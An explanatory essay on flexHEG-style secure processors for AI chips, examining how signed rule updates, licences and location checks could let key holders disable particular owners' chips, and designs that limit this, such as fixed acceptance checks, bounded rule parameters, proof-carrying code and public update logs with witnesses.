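# Limits built into AI chips to stop rule updates from targeting particular owners

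## How a rule update could disable one owner's AI chips

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Developers of the most capable models need very large numbers of them, and their supply chain is highly concentrated, so many proposals for governing AI start with the chip. Some of these proposals would put a small secure processor beside or inside each AI chip. That processor would check the chip's work against a set of rules, called the ruleset, and block any work that broke them. A file with the right digital signatures could change the rules after the chip had left the factory.

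A key holder, meaning a person or body whose signature the chips require to update their rules, would have power over machines that other people had bought. It could slow or switch off the chips of a commercial rival, a political critic or a company out of favour. One possible safeguard is for the chip itself to limit which updates it accepts. It might accept only rules that apply identically to every chip, or only changes that permit more computation than before. As far as the published literature shows, nobody has built such a limit, and only a few pages discuss the idea directly.

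### The flexHEG design

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposal based on a concept from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a substitute for a trusted inspector. Rival states might agree to restrain AI development if each could be sure that the others were complying, but no inspector exists whom all of them would trust with their secrets. A chip that checked compliance itself and reported only the result might serve instead.

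The design has two main components. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and can read and block the data and instructions going in and out. Ideally its design is open source and simple enough for outsiders to audit. A secure enclosure surrounds both the processor and the AI chip, with sensors that detect a break-in. When they detect one, circuits inside erase the secret keys and can also ruin the AI chip, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The enclosure stops an owner from cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit, but it does not protect the owner from the rules the processor enforces.

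A guarantee processor can enforce rules directly, or it can only produce attestations, which are signed statements about the chip's identity, software or work. Attestations leave any consequences to courts and governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a longer report that ARIA commissioned, notes that the attestation-only version gives states no coercive power they did not already have. The danger of a hostile update comes from the processor's ability to enforce rules.

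All of this exists on paper and in early prototypes. In 2024 flexHEG's designers described a proof of concept, then being built from off-the-shelf parts, that would cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet their security requirements in full. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty hardware mechanisms and places flexHEG among those that still require research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. That rating slightly understates the progress on prototypes, but it is fair for anything meant to withstand a determined owner. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still lists kill switches and firmware licensing as proposals. Some of the underlying technology is already on sale. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 chip verifies the signature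 on its own firmware at start-up and can attest to its state, and that Intel sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features by licence.

### One update, from signature to installation

Suppose the key holders decide that no chip may take part in a training run above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) unless the model has passed a safety test. They write the rule into the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level code it runs, and compile it into a new file called a policy update. If the source code is public, as the designers intend, an owner can compile it too and confirm that the file contains what the key holders announced.

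Next, the key holder signs the file. Each key holder has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that the manufacturer stored in the guarantee processor during assembly. Software reduces the file to a short fingerprint called a hash, and the key holder uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Nobody without the private key can produce that signature, and altering a single character of the file changes the hash and invalidates the signature.

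The key holders publish the signed file, and the operator of a data centre downloads it or carries it in on a drive. The guarantee processor then runs its acceptance check, the code that decides whether to install an update. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a version in which the processor recomputes the hash, tests each signature against its stored public keys, and approves the file if it has enough valid signatures from different signers. Rollback protection also rejects files with an outdated version number, so an owner cannot go back to older, laxer rules. If the file passes, its ruleset replaces the old one. An update may also rewrite the acceptance check, changing who can sign the next update or how many signatures it needs.

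The processor does not examine what the new rules do at any point in this sequence, and a valid signature shows only who approved the file.

An operator who dislikes the 10²⁶ rule can still easily avoid it by not installing the file. One of the designers' two measures against this is to give each update an expiry date, tracked by a clock inside the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give three months as an example, and perhaps one month for the earliest versions, so that key holders can fix newly found bugs quickly. If the operator has not installed a newer update by the expiry date, the device locks down. In a less severe variant, it falls back on a baseline ruleset, which always permits a minimum amount of computation.

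The other device is an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip stops or restricts its work. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each licence also states the lowest firmware version it allows. If a chip running version 11 receives a licence that requires version 12, it stays blocked until the operator installs version 12. Licences, like updates, can travel by any channel, so a data centre with no internet connection can still receive them, for example through a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out.

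Shorter licences make new rules take effect sooner, but very short ones are a burden to renew. An operator with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months. In the talk *flexHEG*, which sets out his requirements for the system, Dalrymple (2025) wanted policies that could change perhaps every ten minutes, fast enough to respond to an AI catastrophe in progress. If chips needed new permission to compute that often, an owner who lost it would have only ten minutes' notice.

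Licences can also serve as a remote off-switch. Petrie and colleagues argue that they are the only reliable way to build one, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a message telling it to stop, whereas withholding a licence requires no message. Other designs use the same principle. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. According to Ansari, each block halts a piece of essential circuitry when its authorised allowance runs out. Ansari also describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, under which a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its performance.

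### Why the designers wanted rules that can change

The designers made the rules updatable because they doubted that anyone could write the right ones in advance. They rejected fixing the rules at the factory, although that would be simpler and would prevent later updates from targeting anyone. Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody can easily predict what rules and checks a technology will need as it develops, and that regulation that cannot adapt becomes outdated, too blunt or ineffective. They described several of the dangers they had in mind, such as AI systems escaping human control, as speculative to varying degrees, and wanted key holders to be able to adapt the mechanism to whichever dangers turned out to be real.

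The slow pace of hardware makes the difficulty worse. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all leading chip designs might take 1 to 4 years, and that a chip generation remains useful for frontier work until 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Together that makes 3.7 to 7.9 years before chips with the mechanism displace chips without it. Rules written at the start of that period and never revised would be badly out of date by the end of it. (The older chips would meanwhile go on working outside any such regime, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out.)

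The 2024 proposal uses a cap on the size of any one neural network to show how a fixed rule can become outdated. A developer could get around the cap with a mixture of experts, a system made of several networks that each handle some of the inputs and exchange little data with one another. The guarantee processor cannot easily detect that the network it is checking is one expert in a larger system. Key holders who can issue updates can tighten the cap to allow for this, but if the rules were fixed in the hardware, they would have to wait for new chips. Security flaws raise the same problem, since a bug in code that can't be updated remains for the life of the chip.

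Dalrymple also had a political reason for letting updates change who signs later updates. A scheme might begin with one government, or a few, and bring in others later. Updates could then add key holders without anyone having to manufacture new chips.

Because a chip must take regular updates to keep running, its owner could be forced to install arbitrarily restrictive rules. The designers, Petrie and colleagues, called this "an important problem" in 2024, and suggested requiring signatures from several parties or letting every chip return permanently to a baseline ruleset.

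### Rules for everyone and decisions about one owner

In their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues write that a ruleset "would generally be the same for everyone", so whoever sets it could not easily exert arbitrary power over a particular actor. A rule is uniform in this sense if its text is identical for every chip in the fleet (all the chips that accept updates from the same key holders) and does not refer to the identity of a chip or its owner.

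Uniform rules protect chip owners because a restriction aimed at one of them applies to all. To cripple one laboratory by banning large training runs, a key holder would have to ban them at every other laboratory too, including friendly ones, and could expect all of them to object.

The alternative is discretionary enforcement, in which an authority acts against a chosen device or owner, for example by refusing a licence. The flexHEG authors do not regard this as abuse in itself. A chip cannot detect some kinds of misconduct. Searching a computer system for vulnerabilities looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them, and an authority that learns of the intent by other means may want to stop that one user. Aarne and Petrie describe another legitimate use. A state that reports some chips as lost might be running them in a hidden data centre. Other states would have less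 reason to suspect this if it could prove that it had denied licences to the missing chips.

Features that sound purely technical, such as location checks, can also give someone the power to disable a particular owner's chips. In a location check, a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, called a landmark, and the delay puts a rough limit on how far away the chip can be. If the chip cannot confirm that it is somewhere permitted, it restricts itself. If the signals identify the chip, the landmark's operator can shut it down by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous signals as a partial remedy, but note in a footnote that the authority could refuse to answer them.

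The word "generally" in Aarne and Petrie's description of rulesets expresses an expectation about how key holders will behave, which the published acceptance check does not enforce. A guarantee processor runs general-purpose code and holds its own identity key for attestation. Code that can read a chip's identity can also apply different rules to different chips, and a check that only counts signatures will accept that code like any other. Aarne and Petrie nearly concede this, writing that no clear mechanism could ensure fully neutral rules, with the possible exception of rules about future rules.

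### Four ways to target an owner

Targeting means using an update, a licence or a refusal to make one chosen owner's chips work worse than others'. Given the machinery above, a key holder could go about it in four ways:

- Write a rule that names devices: a new ruleset halves the speed of every chip whose serial number is on a list, and all the chips on the list belong to one laboratory.
- Send different updates to different owners: one company receives a file with a low ceiling on training runs, while its competitors receive a file with a high one.
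- Refuse to renew: a ministry issues next quarter's operating licences to every data centre in the country except one.
- Write a neutral rule that fits only one owner: the ruleset slows a particular type of chip, which only one country's developers use in quantity.

Aarne and Petrie discuss the last of these. Other states with enough combined votes could pass a ruleset that throttles a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state, perhaps over a political dispute or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Their reports also cover refusal to renew at some length. The flexHEG reports do not work through a rule that names devices. That possibility is an inference from how the guarantee processor operates.

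They do describe a similar attack. All the key holders agree on a stricter ruleset, and then one of them, or a small group, secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset for use in some of its own data centres. Chips running on the extension cannot detect that a newer update exists. This attack benefits the cheater instead of harming a chosen victim, but it exploits the same weakness, which is that a chip can check only the file it receives and not what other owners received.

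### What a limit must guarantee

The threat comes from whoever gains control of the keys, which could be a faction within a government, a security agency, or a company, since some licensing proposals have the chip's manufacturer issue the permissions. They could gain control legally. For example, an agency might receive the keys by statute for one purpose and later use them for another. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it creates a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

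In response to fears of this kind, Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that a government set on controlling AI could already allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and order those companies to watch their customers. This argument is stronger at home, where a ministry can send inspectors, than abroad, where a signed update or a missing licence can affect chips that no inspector could visit. Cost matters too, and the same group acknowledged in 2025 that whoever sets the rules can exert great power over the chips "very cheaply".

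Requiring more signatures does not rule out a targeted update, because the signers may all agree to harm a particular company or country. The update will then pass the acceptance check, since every signature is valid. The signers may also come under the control of one party, as when a single government gains control over several agencies and firms that were supposed to restrain one another.

A limit on targeting therefore has to work even when every signature is valid. The key holders should not be able to make a chosen owner's chips do less than the rest of the fleet is allowed to do, either by signing an update or by refusing to sign one. An acceptance check doesn't protect an owner whose licence has not arrived, because the check runs only when a file arrives.

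Designers could try to stop updates from targeting particular owners in two ways. They could require uniform rules, so that any restriction on one owner applies to all. Or they could adopt a loosen-only rule, called a "ratchet" in the flexHEG proposal, under which an update may permit more computation but never less, so owners keep whatever they could already run. The loosen-only rule is weaker in one respect, because key holders could still loosen the rules for everyone except an owner they dislike.

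Dalrymple's requirements fall slightly short of the guarantee. He asks that the hardware never impair an owner's ability to run computations "except according to transparently disclosed policies", and that no authority have a secret way to shut somebody down. Disclosure would expose a list of forbidden serial numbers, but a government confident of its position might publish the list and enforce it anyway. He also asks that updates be able to restrict future policies irreversibly, so that key holders can limit what they can do later. That would be enough to support a real limit, but the report he co-wrote two months later judged restrictions on future updates most likely infeasible in early versions of the technology.

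## Placing the limit where no update can remove it

Petrie and Aarne give about twenty lines of pseudocode for the acceptance check, which approves a file once k of the n authorised signers have signed it. This is called k-of-n approval. If k is 5 and n is 7, any five signers can change the rules and any three can block a change.

Counting an update's signatures doesn't limit what the update can do, so enforcing a limit requires another test. If that test is in the function that counts signatures, an update can remove it by replacing the function.

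### How two updates remove a limit

Suppose the acceptance check has an extra line that rejects any ruleset containing a serial number. Key holders who want to slow one laboratory's chips can sign two files. The first leaves the rules alone and installs a new acceptance check without the extra line. The old check accepts this file because it contains no serial number. The second file contains the laboratory's serial numbers, and the new check accepts it. Both files carry valid signatures, and an owner whose licence requires the latest version has to install both.

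The same two steps work against any limit L held in updatable code. The first update complies with L but installs a check that no longer enforces it, and the second update violates L. If the code were open source, anyone could see that the limit had been removed, but an owner who must keep updating could do little about it.

Designers could try to protect the limit by having the chip reject any update whose new acceptance check does not also enforce it. But no general method can determine whether unfamiliar code enforces the limit. The chip could instead accept only updates that leave the check exactly as it was, but then the designers might as well put the check in memory that nobody can rewrite.

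### A fixed check, with rules as data

Petrie and colleagues named the two main ingredients in 2025: a formal language for writing rules, and a bottom layer of firmware that cannot be updated. They did not work out a design, but one can be put together in four steps from their reports and from comparable systems.

The first step is to choose the memory that will hold the acceptance check. The contents of mask read-only memory are part of the wiring pattern that the factory prints on every chip. Fuses and antifuses are tiny links that a machine can change once, after manufacture. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts its licence-checking keys in mask memory because somebody writing antifuses later could enter the wrong keys, by accident or on purpose. This reasoning is even stronger for a limit on targeting, because a factory could burn a different check into the fuses of one customer's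 chips, whereas one set of masks prints the same check on every chip.

Nobody can replace keys in mask memory if they are stolen, or add keys for the later members that Dalrymple has in mind. Designers can solve both problems by putting the check in read-only memory and the list of signers in protected memory that an update can rewrite. New signers can then approve rules without being able to remove the limit.

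Next, each update has to be a short document rather than a program. It would be written in a rule language of named quantities, comparisons and numbers, and a fixed interpreter on the chip would read it. Petrie and Aarne expect the number of linked accelerators and the number of operations behind an output to be among the simpler properties to check, so a first rule language might contain little else. A cap on training runs would be written as a name followed by a number. If the language has no term for sending a message to an authority, no rule can require such a message.

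The third step limits each number to a range. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a parameter within a set range might need fewer signatures than changing the whole system. If the range is in the fixed part of the chip, no quantity of signatures can override it. If the training cap's range were 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ operations, key holders could cut the cap by up to a factor of 1,000 after an alarming discovery, but not to zero.

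The last component is a version counter that prevents rollback to older firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls rollback protection critical wherever firmware-based rules change over time. Here the counter restricts key holders as well as owners, because key holders cannot reinstall a version that predates a promise they have made.

A row of antifuses makes a counter that physically cannot run backwards. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that 2,000 of them would cover daily licences for five years. Dalrymple's updates, which come every ten minutes, would use about 263,000 in the same time, so a system that updates that often would probably need another kind of protected memory. Burning an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the circuit, which an attacker might cut off, so the chip should confirm that the count has changed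 before it installs anything.

With these four parts, the acceptance check looks roughly like this. Each parameter is defined so that a larger number permits more computation, and the "floor" is the lowest value an update may set.

```
In read-only memory:    this check, the rule parser, MAX, K_MIN
In protected memory:    signers, k, version, floor, rules

accept(update, signatures):
    h = hash(update)
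    if valid_distinct_signers(h, signatures, signers) < k:    reject
    if update.version <= version:                             reject

    new = parse(update.rules)
    if new is not valid in the rule language:                 reject

    for each parameter p:
        if update.floor[p] < floor[p]:                        reject
        if new[p] < update.floor[p] or new[p] > MAX[p]:       reject

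    if update.k < K_MIN or update.k > size(update.signers):   reject

    replace signers, k, version, floor and rules together
    accept
```

The signature test comes from Petrie and Aarne, and the tests after it apply even when every key holder has signed. An update that required more signatures than there are signers would block all later updates, so the test on k, the number of signatures required, rejects it. A rule that updates may only loosen restrictions would need one more test, comparing the new rules with the old.

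The two-update attack now fails at the first file, because an update has no field in which to supply a new acceptance check.

### Giving up a power for good

The floors in the pseudocode provide the irreversible restrictions on future policies that Dalrymple asked for. Suppose the key holders sign an update that raises the floor for the training cap from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶. They can then never ban a run of 10²⁶ operations or fewer, because each new floor must be at least as high as the last.

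Dalrymple's wording would cover any irreversible restriction, including one that hurts owners, so the direction of the restriction matters. If an update could also lower the maximum permanently, a hostile group that held the keys for one day could set the training cap at 10²⁵, and its successors could not undo it. The pseudocode therefore keeps the maximum in read-only memory and lets only the floor move.

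Even a promise that limits the key holders' power can turn out to be a mistake. They might raise the floor, giving up the power to forbid training with 10²⁵ operations, before researchers find that a model trained with that much computation can do serious harm. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues left open how a chip should recover from a bad update without weakening its security. Key holders can undo an ordinary bad rule by signing the old rules again under a higher version number, but they cannot lower a floor raised in error.

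Petrie and colleagues also doubt that people with the power to set rules would limit their own power. Rule-setters have some reason to do so at the start, when they still need others to join. Aarne and Petrie point out that restrictions on future rules would make k-of-n voting more acceptable, since a state without a veto would have less to fear from being outvoted. That incentive is weaker once the chips are in wide use, so the important limits ought to be in place before the first sale.

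### Why a chip cannot vet arbitrary code

A rule language restricts updates severely, but if updates were ordinary programs, no fixed check could determine for every update whether it targets particular owners. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

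The same argument applies to targeting. For any program P, someone could write an update that runs P and then, if P stops, halves the speed of chip number 4711. A check that could always tell whether an update targets a particular chip could therefore also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

A real chip has finite memory, so in principle somebody could check all its possible states, but there are far too many for this to be practical. A hostile programmer also has easier methods, such as writing code that runs normally for a year and then causes harm on a certain date, or does so only when it receives a particular input.

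Petrie and Aarne raise these theorems when discussing the programs that owners run. They are unsure how much the theorems matter there, because a guarantee processor can log what a program actually did. An acceptance check has no such log, since it happens before the update runs. Under the theorems, a check that never passes a bad program is still possible, but it will also reject some good ones.

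### Restricted programs and attached proofs

Linux already has a check of this kind. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash or take over the machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the verifier first rejects programs with loops or unreachable instructions. It then simulates the possible paths through the program, tracking the type and range of the value in each register (a storage slot in the processor). If a program tests whether a number exceeds 8, for instance, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on one branch and a maximum of 8 on the other. The kernel does not load a program that might read or write outside its permitted memory.

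This method also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes x bytes into an 800-byte space and then writes at most 800 − x more. The program can never overflow the space, but the verifier tracks x and 800 − x separately. Each can be as large as 800, so the verifier calculates a maximum total of 1,600 and rejects the program.

Proof-carrying code avoids much of this loss by having the program's author prove that the program is safe. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it, and the system checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can take a great deal of computing, but checking that each step follows from earlier ones is mechanical. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this on programs that filter network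 traffic. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check, and the programs then ran with no further checks. The proof that Cai and colleagues print for the 800-byte example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

Requiring a proof suits a limit on key holders because a proof's validity does not depend on who signs it. An update could contain real code, with a proof that the code never blocks a training run below the floor. The chip would reject any update that lacked a valid proof, even if every key holder had signed it.

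The hard part is stating what to prove. "Never writes outside this memory" has an exact meaning, and so does "never blocks a run below 10²⁵ operations", provided the chip can count operations. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can state precisely enough that future rulesets should not favour or harm particular states. Petrie and colleagues have the same doubt about "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home". Each term would need a definition in the rule language, which must be general enough to be useful and simple enough for people to reason about. This seems a more lasting obstacle than the programming. It is also a reason to prefer modest limits, such as a minimum value for a threshold, to a general ban on unfairness.

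### Flaws that nobody can patch

Fixing code in place gives up the two advantages of updates, which are new rules and security patches. Blocking new rules is the purpose of a limit, but Petrie and Aarne count the loss of security patches as a major drawback.

In 2019 a security researcher disclosed a flaw, known as checkm8, in the read-only start-up code of the chips in iPhones from the 4S to the iPhone X. Apple could leave the flaw out of newer chips, but no software update could remove it from phones already sold.

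A proof checker can have serious flaws too, even though its job sounds simple. Cai and colleagues examined a checker of about 5,000 lines written for the Linux kernel and found 13 previously unknown bugs. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong. For certain kinds of step, it read the premises but accepted whatever conclusion the proof gave. They showed that an attacker could forge proofs and get unsafe programs accepted. Kernel developers can replace a faulty checker, but if this one had been stored in a chip's read-only memory, all 13 bugs would have been permanent.

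The consequences of a flaw in an acceptance check depend on the kind of flaw. If the check fails to enforce a floor, owners must again rely on the key holders to behave well. If it accepts forged signatures, owners can install any rules they like and the whole scheme stops working. If it rejects valid updates, chips that need regular updates will eventually lock down, including those of owners who have done nothing wrong.

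*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of costly chips. It adds that most high-performance chips appear to be designed without important security practices, such as having outside experts try to break into the chips.

One way to limit the damage is to put the guarantee processor on a part that operators can swap. Petrie and Aarne describe a standard plug-in server control module, which a data centre can replace without replacing the motherboard. But the module is off the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. Whoever supplies the replacements would also get another chance to alter the check.

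The other remedy is to prove the fixed code correct before manufacture. Dalrymple cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs, and expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper. Cai and colleagues did this for the kernel's proof checker. Their replacement, also called Keel, has about 6,600 lines of C code and runs 1.3 times as fast as the original. A machine-checked proof shows that it accepts only valid proofs, makes no memory errors, and uses time and memory that grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. A chip's acceptance check would also need that limit on time and memory, because otherwise a single malicious file could keep it running indefinitely.

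Petrie and colleagues were pessimistic about early versions partly because it is hard to get the bottom layer perfectly correct at the first attempt. Keel makes this less of a concern, but the guarantee still depends on the C compiler, the tool that prints out the C code and the researchers' description of how the kernel behaves. On a chip, it would also depend on the hardware.

### How much to fix in place

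Everything above is a reason to keep the fixed part small. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes security blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, most of them in a signature-checking circuit of roughly 9,000 gates. A version counter and a few range tests would add little, and a handful of engineers could read the whole design.

Such a small check leaves a gap, because other code has to measure what the chip is doing. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations across many chips, each guarantee processor logs every source that contributed to its data and passes the log on with its results. If updates can replace the counting code, a new version could count each operation ten times on one laboratory's chips. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would then stop that laboratory at 10²⁵, even though the published rule and its floor had not changed.

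Making the counting code unchangeable as well would close the gap, but it would have serious drawbacks. The code is likely to need patches because it is long, it has to handle chips dropping out and data arriving from outside, and AI developers keep changing how they train models. Fixing it in place would also limit the rule language to the quantities its designers thought to measure. Petrie and Aarne hope that later checks will detect whether a run uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or whether a developer carried out safety tests properly. A small language of names and numbers could not express those checks.

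A third option is to fix only a proof checker and let the counting code change, as long as each version comes with a proof that it never counts more operations than the chip performed. Correct counting can be defined far more precisely than fair treatment of owners, so it is clearer what the proof must show. Judging by Keel, the fixed part would be a few thousand lines of code, much larger than a signature circuit but probably much smaller than the full enforcement software. Keel also stores 164 algebraic rules as data in a table and applies them with a single fixed routine, so developers can add a rule by proving only that rule sound, without changing the checker.

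The simplest version seems the most realistic for a first generation of chips. It would have a fixed check, a few numerical parameters, and counting code simple enough to be fixed too, and it would enforce crude rules. The proof-carrying version is better in theory, but nobody has yet written down the property to be proved for a real AI chip.

### Checking that the chip matches the design

A published check protects owners only if the factory builds that same check into the chips. An auditor would first compile the public source code and confirm that the result matches the contents specified for the read-only memory, then examine the chips themselves. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing the open design with physical scans of randomly selected chips, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes taking apart and imaging a sample. A chip's own attestation can't replace this inspection,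 because a chip with an altered check could sign a false statement about itself.

Mask memory is easier to check by sampling, because its contents are part of the printed pattern and chips made with the same masks share them. Fuses can differ from chip to chip, so finding no problems in a sample is weaker evidence about the rest.

If a fraction f of the chips has been altered, a random sample of n chips will include at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1% are altered, examining 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding one. But a factory targeting a single small company might alter only one chip in 10,000 across the whole fleet, and a 95% chance would then require examining about 30,000 chips. The company would do much better to sample its own deliveries. If half of its chips were altered, examining five would find at least one altered chip 97% of the time.

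Imaging shows that a chip matches its design, but the design itself may contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest an international review in which the designers justify every choice, or a new design that rival states develop together.

States that cannot cooperate even that far might each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and run only when they agreed, so a hidden flaw in one would be harmless unless the other shared it. But either builder could stop the chip by secretly programming its processor to disagree. Petrie and Aarne's version, with three processors and a two-thirds vote, would prevent any one builder from doing this, though it requires a third manufacturer independent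 of the other two.

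## Giving every chip the same rules

The acceptance check described above limits how far an update can go, but key holders could still send one company a training cap of 10²⁵ operations and everyone else a cap of 10²⁸. To give every chip the same rules, a design has to stop the rules from reading anything that identifies a chip or its owner, let each chip confirm that it has the same update as the rest of the fleet, and issue licences and location replies without revealing who requested them. The flexHEG reports describe parts of such a design, but nobody has combined them for an AI chip. Most of the components that already work come from film discs, web security and Apple's cloud.

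### Keeping identity out of the rules

An update can target particular chips even if every chip receives the same file, as Blu-ray discs show. Under AACS, the discs' copy-protection system, each licensed player holds a different set of secret keys. Each disc carries a block of data from which a player computes the key that unlocks the film, and every copy of a film can carry the same block. If hackers extract a player's keys, the licensing body changes the block on future discs so that this player computes the wrong key while all the others still compute the right one. It did this in 2007 to the PC program WinDVD, whose users had to install a patch to watch new releases.

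A ruleset could do the same with a list of revoked serial numbers. Searching updates for serial numbers would not reliably prevent this. The AACS block contains several encrypted copies of one key, each readable by a different group of players. A revoked player belongs to none of these groups, so it can't decrypt the key even though its serial number doesn't appear in the block.

It is safer to control what the rules can read. If the interpreter that applies the rules has no access to the chip's serial number, its secret keys or any record of its owner, it has nothing to compare with a list and no key with which to open an encrypted block. Stated exactly, for any ruleset R, any workload w and any two chips i and j of the same model:

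```
allow(R, w, i) = allow(R, w, j)
```

Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference, because changing one input (here, the chip's identity) never changes the output. Designers could establish it by showing that no information can flow from the chip's identity to the interpreter. Auditors could also run the same workloads on several chips and compare the results, although this test might miss a rule that doesn't take effect until a certain date.

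The condition is limited to chips "of the same model" because a faster chip may need a different limit. Apple's processors already have both an ECID, which is unique to each chip, and a group ID, which every processor in a class shares. An identity-blind rule could use the group ID, but that ID would identify the owner if only one company bought that chip model.

A guarantee processor still needs its own identity because it signs attestations. Designers could put the signing key in a separate circuit whose output never reaches the interpreter. Otherwise, if the signature scheme always produces the same signature from the same key and message, as some do, a rule that could request a signature on the word "hello" would get back a number unique to that chip and could use it as a serial number.

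Chips also have to tell one another apart when they count operations together. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, even though the two chips had performed only 3,000. Logging the operations from each source separately avoids this double counting. In their scheme, each guarantee processor generates a new session ID when it starts, so the log does not need to contain any permanent identity.

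Some uses that flexHEG's designers propose do involve naming specific devices. For example, Petrie and colleagues want developers to be able to restrict a powerful model to approved chips. Identity-blind rules can allow this if the developer encrypts the model for the chosen chips, because the developer then controls access to its own model without giving the key holders power over who may compute.

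### A public log of updates

Identity-blind rules do little to protect an owner who receives a different file from everyone else. A chip could prevent this by refusing any update that does not appear in a public append-only log, which is a list that anyone can read and nobody can remove an entry from without being noticed.

Web browsers already depend on such logs. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a recognised authority. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and others. Chrome and other browsers now require evidence that a certificate has been submitted to public logs, where a site's owner can spot any certificate they never requested.

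The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Altering any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries it covers.

To prove that an update is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level between that entry and the root. The chip combines these with the update's hash and checks that the result matches the signed root. In a log of 1,000 updates, the proof contains ten hashes, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. The update file can include the proof, so a data centre without an internet connection can use it too. Another short proof shows that a later root extends an earlier one, so nobody has altered or deleted the older entries.

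Logging updates doesn't stop key holders from sending a strict one to some owners and a lax one to others. To prevent this, the chip could use an update's position in the log as its version number, so that only one version 12 can exist. Any owner could then download the newest version, whatever the key holders had sent them.

The deadline for installing a version must also be the same for everyone. Suppose version 12 is lax and version 13 is strict. Key holders could issue one company licences that require version 13 while its rivals' licences still accept version 12. Every file would be public and the same for all companies, but only one company would have to obey version 13. Putting the expiry date in the logged update, as Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration does, prevents this as long as any extension of the date must also be logged. That requirement would also expose the secret extensions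 described earlier, in which a small group keeps an old ruleset valid in its own data centres.

### Detecting a split log

A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one of them only to the victim, an attack cryptographers call a split view. The victim's chips would detect nothing wrong, because each log is internally consistent and its proofs are valid.

Auditors can catch an operator who keeps two logs by exchanging the signed roots they have seen, a practice known as gossip. Two signed roots that cover the same number of entries but have different hashes prove that the operator cheated, since an honest operator would never sign both. But auditors may discover this only after the victim's chips have installed the update, and chips in an isolated data centre cannot take part in gossip at all.

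To prevent the attack, the chip can require independent witnesses to sign the root as well. Each witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only with proof that the new root extends the old one. If there are w witnesses and the chip requires m of their signatures, two conflicting roots could both be accepted only if at least 2m − w witnesses signed both. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, at least four would have to cheat.

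Four witnesses could also stop all updates by refusing to sign. Any increase in the threshold makes the log harder to split but updates easier to block. With a threshold of nine, eight witnesses would have to cheat to split the log, but two could block an urgent security patch.

The witnesses should be parties with a reason to object to targeting, such as large chip owners, rival manufacturers and foreign governments. Using the key holders as witnesses would add little, since the danger is that all of them agree to target an owner. Ordinary updates should not be able to change the witnesses' public keys. Otherwise the key holders could substitute the keys of friendlier witnesses and then split the log.

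Browsers use weaker checks. As Sachde explains in a blog post on transparency logs, they require two signed promises of inclusion and trust the log operators to keep them, rather than verifying that every certificate is in the log. A browser encounters many certificates, but a chip might receive only a few updates a year, so it can easily perform the full check.

### Signing devices that number their signatures

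Aarne and Petrie suggest preventing key holders from signing conflicting updates. Each key holder's private key would sit inside a guarantee processor that puts a serial number or time stamp on everything it signs and keeps a record. Once it had signed update number 12, it would not sign a different update with that number. They propose this as a defence against secret extensions and leave the details to further research.

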